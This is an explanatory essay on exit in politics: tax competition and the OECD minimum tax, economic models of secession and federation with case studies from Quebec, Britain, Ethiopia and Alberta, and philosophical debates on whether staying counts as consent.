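Fiva's results give more support to the critics. He compared 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2000 by the share of government revenue that local or state governments actually controlled. Where that share was 17 percentage points higher, total government spending was lower by about 2 per cent of GDP, with nearly all of the difference in social transfers such as pensions and welfare payments. When Fiva looked only at changes within each country over time, the effect on total spending disappeared, and the effect on transfers was only weakly significant. He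 suggested that decentralisation may reduce redistribution rather than waste.

He also found that governments were larger where local authorities spent more without raising more of the money themselves. Brennan and Buchanan would expect this if grants let governments avoid competition, though people may also want more services when local officials provide them.

### Do high earners leave?

Taxes can stay far apart even where governments compete, as they do in Switzerland. According to Feld and colleagues, a single person who earned 100,000 francs in 2001 paid 19,640 francs in cantonal and local income tax in La Chaux-de-Fonds, but 4,790 in the village of Freienbach. Higher house prices in Freienbach may offset some of that difference, and many people have jobs or families that keep them where they are. Feld and colleagues nevertheless found that cantons raised less tax when competing cantons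 taxed high incomes lightly. Cantons with more tourists, whom they can tax without losing residents, raised more.

Rich people are less mobile than the theory might suggest. In a 2016 study of American tax records, Cristobal Young and colleagues found that about 2.4 per cent of people earning a million dollars or more moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population. High earners are more likely to own businesses and have families, which make moving harder. Their low mobility gives other residents less protection, because a government can tax the rich quite heavily before it loses much revenue.

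Foreigners who have not yet settled respond much more strongly. In 1991 Denmark introduced a low temporary tax rate for highly paid workers from abroad. Henrik Kleven and colleagues found in 2014 that it doubled their number, relative to foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify. But Danes with the same salaries still paid the full rate. Denmark could compete for mobile foreigners without lowering taxes for its settled residents, so the foreigners' mobility did little to protect those residents.

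### A global agreement to limit exit

Companies can often leave more easily than people, since a multinational can move its profits on paper without moving its factories. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to limit this through a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent on companies with annual revenues over €750 million. They negotiated the agreement at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

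Suppose such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there, and if we ignore some deductions in the rules, its home country can collect another €10 million. The low-tax country might as well raise its own rate to 15 per cent, because the company will pay €15 million either way. Brennan and Buchanan thought that competing governments would need a higher government to punish any that undercut the rest. The minimum tax avoids that need by letting some countries collect the tax that others give up.

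Low-tax countries now expect to profit from the OECD's top-up corporate tax. The Irish government forecasts that it will bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to the Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

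The agreement has been weakened by a carve-out for the United States. In November 2026, in *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*, Baker was still asking a tax adviser whether the minimum tax had survived the carve-out. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing 2026) proposes changes that would bring American corporate tax closer to what other countries could do together.

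Critics of tax competition see the 15 per cent minimum tax as similar to the joint tax rise in the ten-state example, and think the extra revenue could pay for services that residents value. On Brennan and Buchanan's view, the minimum is a cartel, and residents gain only if their governments spend enough of the money on them. Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives and looser regulation. For example, a government could collect the full 15 per cent from a company and then return part of it as a subsidy for a new factory.

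## Does a right to secede protect minorities?

Competition among governments mainly protects people who are ready to move themselves or their money. It offers much less to a minority whose members have farmed the same land for centuries and speak a language few others understand. If they make up most of a region's population, however, they could leave the state without moving, by having the region secede. In 1987 James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued that even the possibility of secession limits what a government can take from such a group.

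### What can a ruling coalition take?

*The economics of secession* (Madiès, Rota-Grasiozi and colleagues, 2018) describes Buchanan and Faith's model, in which a coalition controls the government and taxes everyone else. The government provides law and order, which costs a large fixed sum and benefits everybody in the territory, and the coalition shares the remaining revenue. The outsiders cannot vote the coalition out but can form their own state and pay for their own law and order. They stay as long as seceding would leave them no better off.

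In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people who each earn $50,000, law and order costs $4 million a year, or $4,000 each if split equally. If the 400 people outside the coalition of 600 seceded, they would have to pay $10,000 each for their own law and order. The coalition can therefore charge them up to $10,000, or 20 per cent of their income, before they would gain by leaving. That covers the whole $4 million, so the coalition gets law and order free.

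Secession never happens in this model, because the coalition always keeps the tax just low enough to prevent it. The threat of secession therefore protects the outsiders, but they get none of the savings from sharing a state. It also protects small groups less than large ones, even though the smallest are the easiest to outvote. Each member of a group of 100 would have to pay $40,000 for the group's own law and order, so the coalition could take 80 per cent of the group's income.

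Buchanan and Faith left out the change in private incomes, an error that *The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)* corrects. Let G be the cost of law and order, n the number of outsiders, y what each of them earns now and y′ what each would earn after seceding. The most that the coalition can charge each outsider is then

G/n + (y − y′).

If a new border cut the 400 outsiders off from some of their customers and lowered their incomes from $50,000 to $45,000, the coalition could charge them $15,000 instead of $10,000.

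Actual losses may be larger. Madiès and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek that independence has lowered new states' GDP per head by about 20 per cent on average, and that the loss persists in the long run. The former Soviet republics and French colonies lost a great deal, and the successors of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia much less. Many of these countries were also recovering from war or giving up central planning, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new borders. But if secession cost the 400 outsiders a fifth of their income, the coalition could charge them $20,000, twice as much as in the original model.

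### Joining a union because you can leave it

A right to secede can also affect whether a federation forms. In *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, Bahar Leventoglu, Georg Vanberg and Alessandra Waggoner work out when two independent states would both agree to form one. They find that some federations can win unanimous consent only if the members are free to leave.

Suppose two states each produce 10 a year on their own. Together they would produce 20 per cent more, or 24. Each year one of them controls the federal government and proposes how to divide the 24. If the other refuses, there is a deadlock, and each state produces its own 10 but loses 1 to the dispute. The state out of power will therefore accept 9, and the ruling state keeps 15.

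If the two states ruled equally often, each would average 12 and both would want to join. But suppose the stronger state rules for a share p of the time. Compared with staying independent, the weaker state loses 1 in each year out of power and gains 5 in each year in power. It joins only if

5(1 − p) ≥ 1 × p,

so the stronger state must rule no more than five-sixths of the time, or about 83 per cent. If it rules 90 per cent of the time, the weaker state would average 9.6 and refuses to join, although the union would produce 4 more every year than the two states produce apart. The stronger state could promise to hand over 11 a year, but nothing would hold it to the promise once the union existed.

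Now suppose either state can leave by paying a single cost of 0.5, after which it makes 10 a year again. When the weaker state is out of power, the ruling state can no longer leave it more than 0.5 worse off than if it had never joined. The condition for joining becomes

5(1 − p) ≥ 0.5 × p,

which holds as long as the stronger state rules no more than about 91 per cent of the time.

The general result uses T, the amount that the two states gain each year by agreeing instead of deadlocking. Let K be the union's output as a multiple of what the states produce apart, π₁ and π₂ their separate outputs, c the cost of deadlock to each state and s the cost of leaving. Then

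T = (K − 1)(π₁ + π₂) + 2c,

which here is 0.2 × 20 + 2 = 6. Without a right to secede, the weaker state joins if p is at most 1 − c/T. With the right, the limit is (T − c)/(T − c + s).

If the stronger state rules 90 per cent of the time, and both states value next year's output at nine-tenths of this year's, the ruling state has to offer about 9.45 instead of 9. The weaker state then averages just over 10 and the stronger state almost 14. Both consent, and neither secedes. But nearly all the gain from the union goes to the stronger state, much as the coalition in Buchanan and Faith's model kept the savings from a shared government.

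The right makes no difference when the states take turns more evenly, because the weaker state then expects to gain enough from its own years in power to stay for 9. It also matters less when the union is more productive. If the union raised output by 50 per cent instead of 20, the weaker state would join without the right even if the stronger one ruled 91 per cent of the time.

Leventoglu and colleagues assume that leaving costs less than a year of deadlock. If leaving cost 1 or more in the example, the second condition would be no easier to meet than the first, and the right to secede would not make any new unions possible. They argue that the purpose of a secession clause is to lower this cost by providing an orderly procedure. The cost of 0.5 covers only the work of separating the two states, since the model counts lost output separately, but it may still be too low for states that have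 shared an army, a currency and a public debt for a century.

### Threats from rich regions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 against putting a right to secede in a constitution. He thought such a right would, among other harms, raise the stakes of everyday political decisions and "create dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation".

A rich region might pay $5 billion a year to support poorer ones, and stand to lose $3 billion a year by leaving. With a right to secede, it could insist on paying no more than $3 billion, even if it had agreed to the larger sum and nobody had mistreated it. The same calculation restrained the ruling coalition, so the right to secede limits redistribution as well as exploitation. If every region can threaten to leave over every budget, they will all hold out for better terms, and the country will face much of the bargaining that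 made unanimous consent so hard to reach.

Sunstein preferred to protect minorities through federalism, checks and balances, entrenched rights and courts. Leventoglu and colleagues accept that these can serve the same purpose as a right to secede. For example, equal representation in the United States Senate gives small states more influence, which has the same effect as lowering p. But Leventoglu and colleagues point out that a constitution can list only the rights its writers thought of, and that courts may fail to enforce them. Extra votes for small states also let a minority impose its choices on everyone else, whereas a minority that secedes only opts out. Courts have the advantage that one person can challenge an unfair law, while only a whole region can secede, and it is unlikely to do so over a minor injury.

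In *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) argue that a written clause can matter even if a region leaves whenever it would gain by leaving, because the clause can settle what each state expects the others to do. Suppose three states would make 10 a year each on their own and 36 together, but in the union one receives only 9 and the others 13.5 each. If the disadvantaged state tries to leave, the other two can stop it by acting together. They cut its share to 7 for that year, split the remaining 29 and spend 2 each on the effort. If either holds back, the union ends and all three states make 10.

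A state that expects its partner to act will act too, because it gets 12.5 this year and 13.5 in later years instead of 10. If it expects its partner to hold back, it also holds back, because it can achieve nothing alone. In one of these stable outcomes the disadvantaged state stays and accepts 9, and in the other it leaves. A constitutional ban on secession can lead everyone to expect the disadvantaged state to stay, and a right to secede can lead them to expect it to leave.

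A ban on secession can therefore hold a union together, as Sunstein hoped, but it does so by keeping the weak state in a union that leaves it worse off than independence would. Chen and Ordeshook concluded that a state should not want a ban if it expects to be permanently disadvantaged. Their model fixes each state's share in advance, so it cannot show whether a right to leave would make the shares fairer. When Leventoglu and colleagues let the states bargain, the right to leave improved the weaker state's share, but only if the other state was dominant.

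### Does a group need a grievance?

In *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues for allowing secession only as a last resort for groups that have suffered serious injustice from the state. He thinks a state exists partly to help its poorer citizens, so richer citizens cannot escape that obligation by seceding. He names Biafra's attempt to leave Nigeria, Katanga's to leave the Congo and Slovenia's departure from Yugoslavia as plausible cases in which some secessionists wanted to stop subsidising poorer regions.

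Most secessionists claim instead that the state has treated their region unfairly. Allen Buchanan calls one form of this unfairness "discriminatory redistribution", in which taxes or development policies systematically favour some regions at the expense of others without a good moral reason. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary support for the poor, because both move money from one region to another.

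Requiring a grievance would deal with the blackmail Sunstein describes, because the rich region would have to keep paying its $5 billion. It would also weaken the protection James Buchanan and Faith had in mind. The 400 outsiders who pay for everyone's law and order would first have to persuade somebody that the arrangement was seriously unjust. A court in their own country might side with the coalition, and foreign governments might put their own interests first. A region with an unconditional right to leave would not have to prove anything, just as a household with a veto would not. The better rule for protecting minorities depends on whether one worries more about unjust majorities or about regions that leave for selfish reasons.

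Allen Buchanan prefers to give minorities powers within the state, such as control over land use, taxes and schools in their own language. But he warns that governments will be reluctant to grant such powers if they expect a self-governing region to vote for independence next. On this view, an easy right to secede could leave minorities with less self-government than they would otherwise get.

### How many countries would there be?

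Poor regions may also want to secede over redistribution. In a 1997 model by Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland, which Madiès and colleagues summarise, each country votes on an income tax and divides the revenue equally among its residents. A rich region may leave to tax less and a poor one to tax more, although both lose income because their markets shrink. The union can change its tax rate to persuade a region to stay, but there may be no rate that keeps both regions. If the rich region will leave at any rate above 30 per cent and the poor region at any rate below 35, the union will break up even if this makes the country as a whole poorer.

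In Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's model, also from 1997, free secession can produce too many countries. For example, people might be spread evenly along a strip of land 1,000 miles long. Every government costs the same whatever its size, so if a single government would cost each person $100 a year, five would cost each person $500 and seven would cost $700. People also lose $10 a year for every mile between them and their capital, because a distant government's policies suit them less well. Distance can also stand for differences in language or culture.

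With five countries, the average person lives 50 miles from their capital and bears a total cost of $1,000. With seven, the average cost is about $1,057, so five is better on average. But people on the borders live 100 miles from their capital with five countries and about 71 miles with seven. They prefer seven because their cost falls from $1,500 to about $1,414. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, free secession produces the number of countries that suits people on the borders best.

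The people who leave ignore the higher taxes they cause for those who remain, just as the household that moved between two towns ignored the cost of the library it left behind. If people near the capitals could pay those on the borders to accept five countries, everyone could be better off. A unanimity rule would require such payments. The model produces too many countries partly because it leaves them out.

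Dictators' countries, by contrast, tend to be too large, because dictators want to tax as much territory as they can hold and may need the support of only a small part of the population. Alesina and Spolaore explain in *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* that democracy and open trade both lead to more and smaller countries. Madiès and colleagues report that the number of sovereign states rose from 99 in 1960 to 195 in 2017, mainly because of decolonisation and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

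Open trade also makes a threat to secede more effective. If people in a region could sell to the same customers after seceding, they would lose little income by leaving, so a ruling coalition can take less from them while they stay. That depends on other countries keeping their markets open, which a region cannot guarantee. Successive presidents of the European Commission have said that a region leaving a member state would also leave the European Union. To rejoin, it would need the agreement of every member state, including the one it had just left, so seceding might not free it from the need for unanimous consent.

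### The minority inside the new state

A region of 2 million people in a country of 10 million might contain 1.3 million members of a group that always loses national votes and 700,000 members of the national majority. If the region secedes, the first group will win its votes and the second will start to lose them. Fewer people will be on the losing side, but the regional majority will have moved 700,000 people from a government they could influence to one they cannot, without needing their consent.

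A minority within a seceding region could secede in turn only if its members lived close together. Smaller units raise the same problem, as when part of an American school district breaks away to run its own schools. In October 1995, days before Quebec voted on sovereignty, the Cree people of northern Quebec held their own referendum, and more than 95 per cent voted to stay in Canada. Under a unanimity rule, they could have blocked Quebec's departure. Under a right to secede by majority vote, Quebec could have taken them out of Canada unless they had the same right to leave Quebec.

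People may agree almost unanimously to leave a state and still disagree about how to run the new one, and the result can be violent. According to Madiès and colleagues, 94 per cent of voters in Croatia supported independence in a referendum in May 1991. Serbs in the Krajina region took up arms with the backing of the Yugoslav army, and the war lasted until 1995. In 2011 nearly 99 per cent of voters in South Sudan chose to leave Sudan, and civil war broke out in the new country less than three years later.

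Allen Buchanan criticises Western governments for recognising the Yugoslav republics without insisting on guarantees for minorities. He also argues that letting any federal unit secede by majority vote gives people a reason to change who lives there, for example by driving out opponents before the vote. In the 1850s, supporters and opponents of slavery tried to drive each other out of Kansas because a vote would settle whether slavery was legal there. A government that feared secession might also stop members of a minority from moving into a region where they could become a majority. The right to secede would then reduce people's freedom to move, which is the easier form of exit for most individuals.

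Tushnet (2025), in *E Uno Plures*, is more hopeful about negotiated secessions. Each side wants something from the other on many subjects, so they can trade concessions, and they can use existing treaties as models. For instance, a new state might accept rules that protect its minority in return for access to its neighbour's market. The protection lasts only as long as the new state keeps to the treaty. The same problem made the stronger state's promise worthless in the model of federation, although a neighbour that can close its market has some power to enforce the treaty.

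Switzerland gave the inner minority a choice. In 1974 a narrow majority in the Jura region voted to leave the canton of Berne and form a new canton. The southern districts then held their own vote and stayed with Berne, and communes along the new border could choose between the two. The new canton of Jura began in 1979. The town of Moutier had stayed with Berne, but its voters later chose to switch, and it joined Jura in January 2026. These votes carried unusually little risk because everyone stayed in the same country and open economy whichever canton they chose.

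### What have secession clauses done?

Madiès and colleagues cite an estimate that 464 groups in 120 countries made separatist claims between 1945 and 2012. Hardly any had a constitutional right to leave. *From Catalonia to California* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2019) examined 190 national constitutions in force in 2014. Five allowed at least some part of the country to secede, 57 banned secession explicitly or implicitly, and 127 were silent. The five included Sudan and Uzbekistan, which are not on Leventoglu and colleagues' more recent list.

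Ginsburg and Versteeg found that countries with a constitutional right to secede were more likely to break up, but did so less violently. Explicit bans were associated with lower public support for secession. Leaving secession out of the constitution may be the worst choice, because it was associated with both strong secessionist movements and relatively high levels of violence, without improving the movements' chances of success. Vague bans, such as a declaration that the nation is indivisible, had similar results.

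These correlations may overstate the effect of the clauses, because a country is most likely to grant a right to secede when one of its regions is already close to leaving. Sudan's 2005 constitution, for example, followed a long civil war and provided for the vote that created South Sudan. Outcomes have also varied among countries with such a right. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to leave, which may have helped the Soviet Union break up quickly and fairly peacefully. Yugoslavia had a similar right, but its break-up was long and extremely violent.

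Burma and Ethiopia fit the first half of Leventoglu and colleagues' argument well. About two-thirds of Burma's people belonged to the dominant group, and leaders of the smaller peoples in the hills would join a federation only if they could leave it. The 1947 constitution let most states secede after ten years. After Ethiopia's civil war ended in 1991, the ruling party similarly believed that the Oromo, the country's largest ethnic group, would not join a transitional government without a right to secede. The 1994 constitution gave "every Nation, Nationality and People" in the country an unconditional right to secede.

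Neither clause reliably protected minorities later. Burma's army seized power in 1962, partly because it saw demands for federalism as a step towards secession, and the 2008 constitution bans any part of the country from ever leaving. Ginsburg and Versteeg write that political force had kept Ethiopia together and prevented anyone from using the clause. The federal government and the Tigray region still fought a devastating war from 2020 to 2022. A right to leave can win a minority's consent to a union, but it restrains the majority later only if people believe the majority would let the minority go.

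International treaties come closer to the conditions of the theory. Sovereign states must consent before a treaty binds them, and they are hard to force to stay. Leventoglu and colleagues cite a study that found exit clauses in 60 per cent of 142 international agreements. Many federations, by contrast, began when a conqueror or dominant group decided to allow its regions some self-government, and it had little reason to let them leave. Leventoglu and colleagues suggest another reason why so few federations have an exit clause. Some unions would form only if members could trust a right to leave, so they never form when members can't trust it.

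### Quebec, Britain and Alberta

In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.58 per cent to 49.42. Canada's constitution does not mention secession, and in 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada held that neither the constitution nor international law gave Quebec the right to secede unilaterally. But it also held that if a clear majority voted to secede in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The negotiators would have to respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and the rights of minorities, and settle matters such as the national debt. In 2000 Parliament passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge whether a question and a majority are clear enough.

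The ruling does not give a province a right to secede, because the negotiations could fail, but the rest of the country cannot block secession simply by refusing to talk. This is probably safer for a minority inside the province than a right to leave by majority vote, since people outside the province must also accept the terms. But a province that the rest of Canada treated badly would have to negotiate its departure with the governments it was trying to leave.

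The European Union's treaty lets any member withdraw without the others' permission. In February 2016, as Britain approached a referendum on leaving, the other members agreed to several concessions, including limits on welfare payments to newly arrived EU workers. The theory predicts this kind of offer, and Sunstein might have called it a response to blackmail. British voters still chose to leave, by 52 per cent to 48. Britain left in January 2020, after more than three years of political conflict but without violence.

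The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that leaving the European Union will reduce the country's productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that leaving had already reduced GDP by 6 to 8 per cent. These estimates depend on a guess about how Britain would have done had it stayed, but they suggest that other members could have imposed quite large losses on Britain before leaving made economic sense. Many voters also cared about immigration and control over their own laws, and may have thought these worth the economic loss.

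Scotland rejected independence in 2014, and in the 2016 referendum 62 per cent of its voters chose to remain in the European Union. When Britain used its right to leave, the British majority got what it wanted, but Scotland, a nation of more than five million people, had to leave too.

The most recent test came in Alberta on 19 October 2026, when Albertans voted on whether to begin a process that could lead to a later vote on independence. With more than 1.5 million votes counted, 76 per cent had chosen to remain in Canada and about 24 per cent to begin the process, according to the unofficial results in ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Alberta has the fourth-largest proven oil reserves in the world, and Allen Buchanan observed in 1995 that some people in western Canada wanted to leave to stop supporting the poorer eastern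 provinces.

The separatist leader Keith Wilson said that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province "needs to be treated better". That is closer to a demand for better terms than a plan to leave, though other separatists say they will continue their campaign. But a threat to secede has little force when three-quarters of a region's voters have just rejected the first step. The dissatisfied quarter are a minority in Alberta, and they can use secession to protect themselves only if they persuade most Albertans to support it.

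## Does staying count as consent?

Defenders of exit sometimes claim that if a household could leave its town but stays, the town cannot impose a loss on it larger than what the household would lose by leaving. They also sometimes claim that the household has agreed to what the town does. Either claim can be true without the other. A robber may demand only $50 because his victim would risk running away if he demanded more, but the victim has not agreed to pay. A monk who vows to spend his life in a monastery has agreed to its rules, although he has given up the freedom to leave.

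If staying were consent, every town would satisfy a unanimity rule without holding a vote. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains why this idea attracted Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. They based a government's authority on the consent of everyone it governs, so a single refusal could make it illegitimate, and treating residence as consent avoided this problem. But every government has residents, so the argument seems to make even the worst tyranny legitimate.

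### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), people are born free, and only their own consent can place them under a government. Hardly anyone gives this consent in words, so Locke relied on tacit consent, which people give by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even travelling on its roads. This consent binds them only while they do these things. Landowners who sell their land can join another country or help found one on unoccupied land, but they cannot remove the land they owned from the country's territory. But anyone who has consented expressly remains a subject for life unless the government collapses or releases them.

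David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) gives the best-known argument against treating staying as consent. Hume thought it absurd to say that a poor artisan freely chooses to stay in his country when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared this to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

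Hume's other objections apply even to people who could afford to leave. He argued that people can consent only if they believe they have a choice, and that most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born. They would not expect a ban on emigration to end that allegiance, so it can hardly depend on their freedom to leave. Hume thought the closest thing to real tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose laws they already knew.

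Tiebout's families are like Hume's foreigner because they compare towns before choosing one. The likeness doesn't extend to their children, who grow up in a town their parents chose. Even the parents agreed only to the town as it was when they moved in, and that agreement didn't cover a swimming pool their neighbours proposed ten years later.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more modest version of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. This version is more plausible, but it helps least with open dissenters, whose consent matters most. A household that has publicly opposed the pool for a year has probably rebutted the presumption, and a unanimity rule would protect that household.

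### When does silence mean yes?

Simmons agrees that people can consent by doing nothing. In his example, the chairman of a company board proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and so they have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only under five conditions:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
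2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If members could object only by doing a backward handspring, or if the chairman would have objectors dismissed and jailed, their silence would not count as consent. But a member who keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented.

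Nobody has ever asked most residents of a country to make a choice of this kind. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult citizen who dislikes them may take his property and go wherever he likes, so anyone who stays has agreed to obey. A modern state could offer everyone the same choice at eighteen, give them a year to decide and pay the fares of those who could not afford to leave. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that staying would then be consent, since an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary.

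Simmons doubts that staying counts as consent. People usually value their home, family and friends above everything else, and they cannot take these with them. Emigration may therefore be a small disaster for most people, even if their fare is paid.

A person who has not consented may still owe something. Simmons gives the example of someone who joins a baseball game and may have to accept the umpire's decisions without ever having agreed to do so. In the same way, a resident who uses the roads may owe a share of their cost out of fairness or gratitude. But consent was supposed to ensure that the town's decisions leave the resident no worse off, and an obligation of this kind does not ensure that.

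### How easy must leaving be?

Leaving would cost the household in the earlier example $13,000: $8,000 to move and $5,000 because it prefers its town to the best alternative. If the town imposes a loss of $12,000, the household stays. It would go if moving were free, so its decision to stay shows only that moving is expensive.

If the loss is $3,000, the household would stay even if moving were free. This is closer to consent, because the household still prefers its town to any other. It has accepted the town as a whole, but it would have vetoed the decision if it could.

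Staying is also a weaker sign of consent when the alternatives are bad. A woman who can move freely among ten towns that all ban her religion has not agreed to the ban. Her staying could begin to count as agreement only if some other town allowed her religion, was otherwise about as good and would let her in. A member of a swimming club with a similar club across the road easily has such an alternative, but few citizens have one to their country.

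### Buchanan's slave contract

Consent matters more in Buchanan's theory than in most economics, because he thought there was no other standard for judging politics. Georg Vanberg (2021) explains in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole* that Buchanan saw politics as a complicated kind of exchange, in which unanimous agreement has the same role as willingness to trade in a market.

Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that Buchanan's theory cannot exclude agreements made under duress. Buchanan thought people have no natural rights and create rights by agreeing to respect them. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined a world without law in which some people are strong enough to kill the others. The weak might accept slavery to stay alive, while the strong would gain the labour of the weak and spend less on fighting. Both sides would be better off than before,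 so Buchanan counted the result as a kind of contract.

Buchanan was trying to explain slavery, and he called it plainly unfair. But he held that any change to people's rights needs the consent of everyone who holds them, which would give slaveowners a veto over abolition. He never discussed this implication. He was willing to ignore unreasonable people who block a change that does them no harm, but abolition takes something from slaveowners. A government could buy their consent, and Britain did compensate slaveowners when it legislated for abolition in 1833. But under Buchanan's rule, slaves would remain enslaved if their owners refused every offer.

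The philosopher David Gauthier pointed out in 1986 that slaves would walk away if someone removed their chains and guards. Buchanan replied that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that a slave with a master nearby has no feasible independent life. Buchanan's test has the strange result that a master can avoid coercing his slaves by making their escape impossible.

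Meadowcroft's remedy is to add a right of exit. An arrangement would count as consensual if people would stay in it when free to leave. Slaves could then leave without their owners' permission. The right would not let a government rewrite any other terms of an agreement.

Buchanan valued exit, but he refused to assume that people had a right to it before any agreement, because he thought this would impose an outsider's values. He criticised the philosopher Robert Nozick for assuming rights without explaining where they came from. Meadowcroft therefore tries to derive a right to exit from Buchanan's own beliefs. Buchanan thought that people, unlike dogs, can decide to change their own character, and that they want liberty to become who they want to be. He also thought that people create rights in everyday life without any formal agreement, as when they respect a queue. Even a thief who takes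 a wallet in Central Park accepts that it belonged to the victim. Meadowcroft concludes that putting someone in chains violates rights of this everyday kind, whatever the law says.

The derivation only partly succeeds. Wanting liberty does not by itself give people a right to it, as Buchanan would have pointed out. The comparison with a stolen wallet is weak because the thief and the victim agree about who owns the wallet. Slaveowners did not agree that slaves owned themselves, and most of their free neighbours sided with them. Slave societies therefore generally recognised the wrong rights, which is a problem for any account that derives rights from general recognition.

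Buchanan's reason for relying on consent provides a better argument. He treated agreement as evidence that people expect to gain, but it is very weak evidence if one party can first threaten to kill the other. His theory therefore needs some rule against such threats, and a right of exit is a natural candidate. Meadowcroft also quotes Buchanan's view that people are always ends and never merely means, which rules out slavery directly. But that view is a moral principle, and Buchanan had hoped to judge politics without imposing one.

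### Is freedom to leave enough?

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) puts a right of exit at the centre of his theory. He pictures a free society as a sea with many islands, each a group that lives by its own rules. The rules may be harsh and unequal, as long as members can leave. Most liberals think that freedom to join and leave groups is necessary for a free society. Norton (2021) observes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that Kukathas is unusual in thinking it sufficient.

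In a lecture published in 2001, Kukathas compared two imaginary societies and called the choice between them "invidious". In the Federation of Liberty, no group can demand the return of a member who escapes, but outsiders may not use force to get members out. Some groups might keep their members ignorant of any other life, and some might even keep slaves. In the Union of Liberty, a central court makes every group respect its members' freedom. Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to capture that court and impose their own idea of freedom on everyone else.

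Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought that defenders of such groups overlooked home life. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she points out that religious and cultural minorities often care most about controlling the law on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, which affects women and girls more than men and boys. Home is also where children first learn what they can expect from life. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argues that rights of exit have to be realistic. A woman who left school at thirteen, married at seventeen and would lose her children if she divorced may be legally free to leave but could hardly do so, while her brother, with a trade and some savings, might leave easily.

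Leaving can be ruinous for men too. Hutterites, a Christian group, hold property in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members of one colony any share of its assets. The laws in the *Crito* at least let a dissatisfied Athenian leave with his property.

Kukathas accepts many of these facts. His lecture describes women whose upbringing taught them that they had no choice about how to live. He and Okin disagree mainly about what follows from them. Okin thinks a group's authority over people who cannot realistically leave needs some other justification. Kukathas thinks a government strong enough to reform every group would be a greater danger.

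Kukathas's fear of central power is a serious reason for outsiders not to intervene, but it does not show that the members have consented. A neighbouring country may be right not to invade a dictatorship even though the dictator's subjects have not consented to his rule. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience* (2021), share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience, but argue that a mere right not to be prevented from leaving is too weak to achieve it. Fagan, in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006), likewise distinguishes between having the right to leave and being able to use it.

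Okin's position also has difficulties. People can realistically leave a group only if they have at least some schooling and money that it does not control, so the government would have to interfere with how the group raises its children. Outsiders may also misread a group's practices. In a reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many women also want better treatment inside their community rather than a way out. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that leaving can mean giving up a whole world, and that state intervention often serves minority women badly too.

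### What happens to those who remain?

Women who want to stay and change their community need voice, and other people's departures can weaken it. Hirschman warned that the members who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave when it declines. He thought this was one reason the Nigerian railway stayed so bad after its customers had switched to trucks. In *Effective Voice*, Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider (2020) recall his "lazy monopolist", who is glad to see the most demanding customers go. A religious community's leaders may likewise be glad when its most independent young people leave.

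Other writers reply that people with somewhere else to go are harder to ignore. In Scott Gehlbach's 2006 formal model of exit and voice, the option to leave can strengthen members' bargaining position with their leaders. In 2011 the political theorist Mark Warren argued that democracies should take exit as seriously as votes, because it can be an easy way to give power to people who have little voice.

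Both effects can occur in the same school. Suppose a school receives $10,000 a year for each pupil, and the parents of 40 pupils threaten to move them unless it improves its science teaching, which would cost $150,000 a year. If the 40 left, the school would lose $400,000 of income and save $200,000. The head would rather pay for the teaching than lose the net $200,000, so the threat works, and the other pupils benefit too. But if the school would save $300,000 when the 40 left, it would lose only $100,000, so the head would let them go. The remaining parents would then have the same poor science teaching and fewer allies. If the school's budget did not depend on its enrolment, the head might be glad to see them leave.

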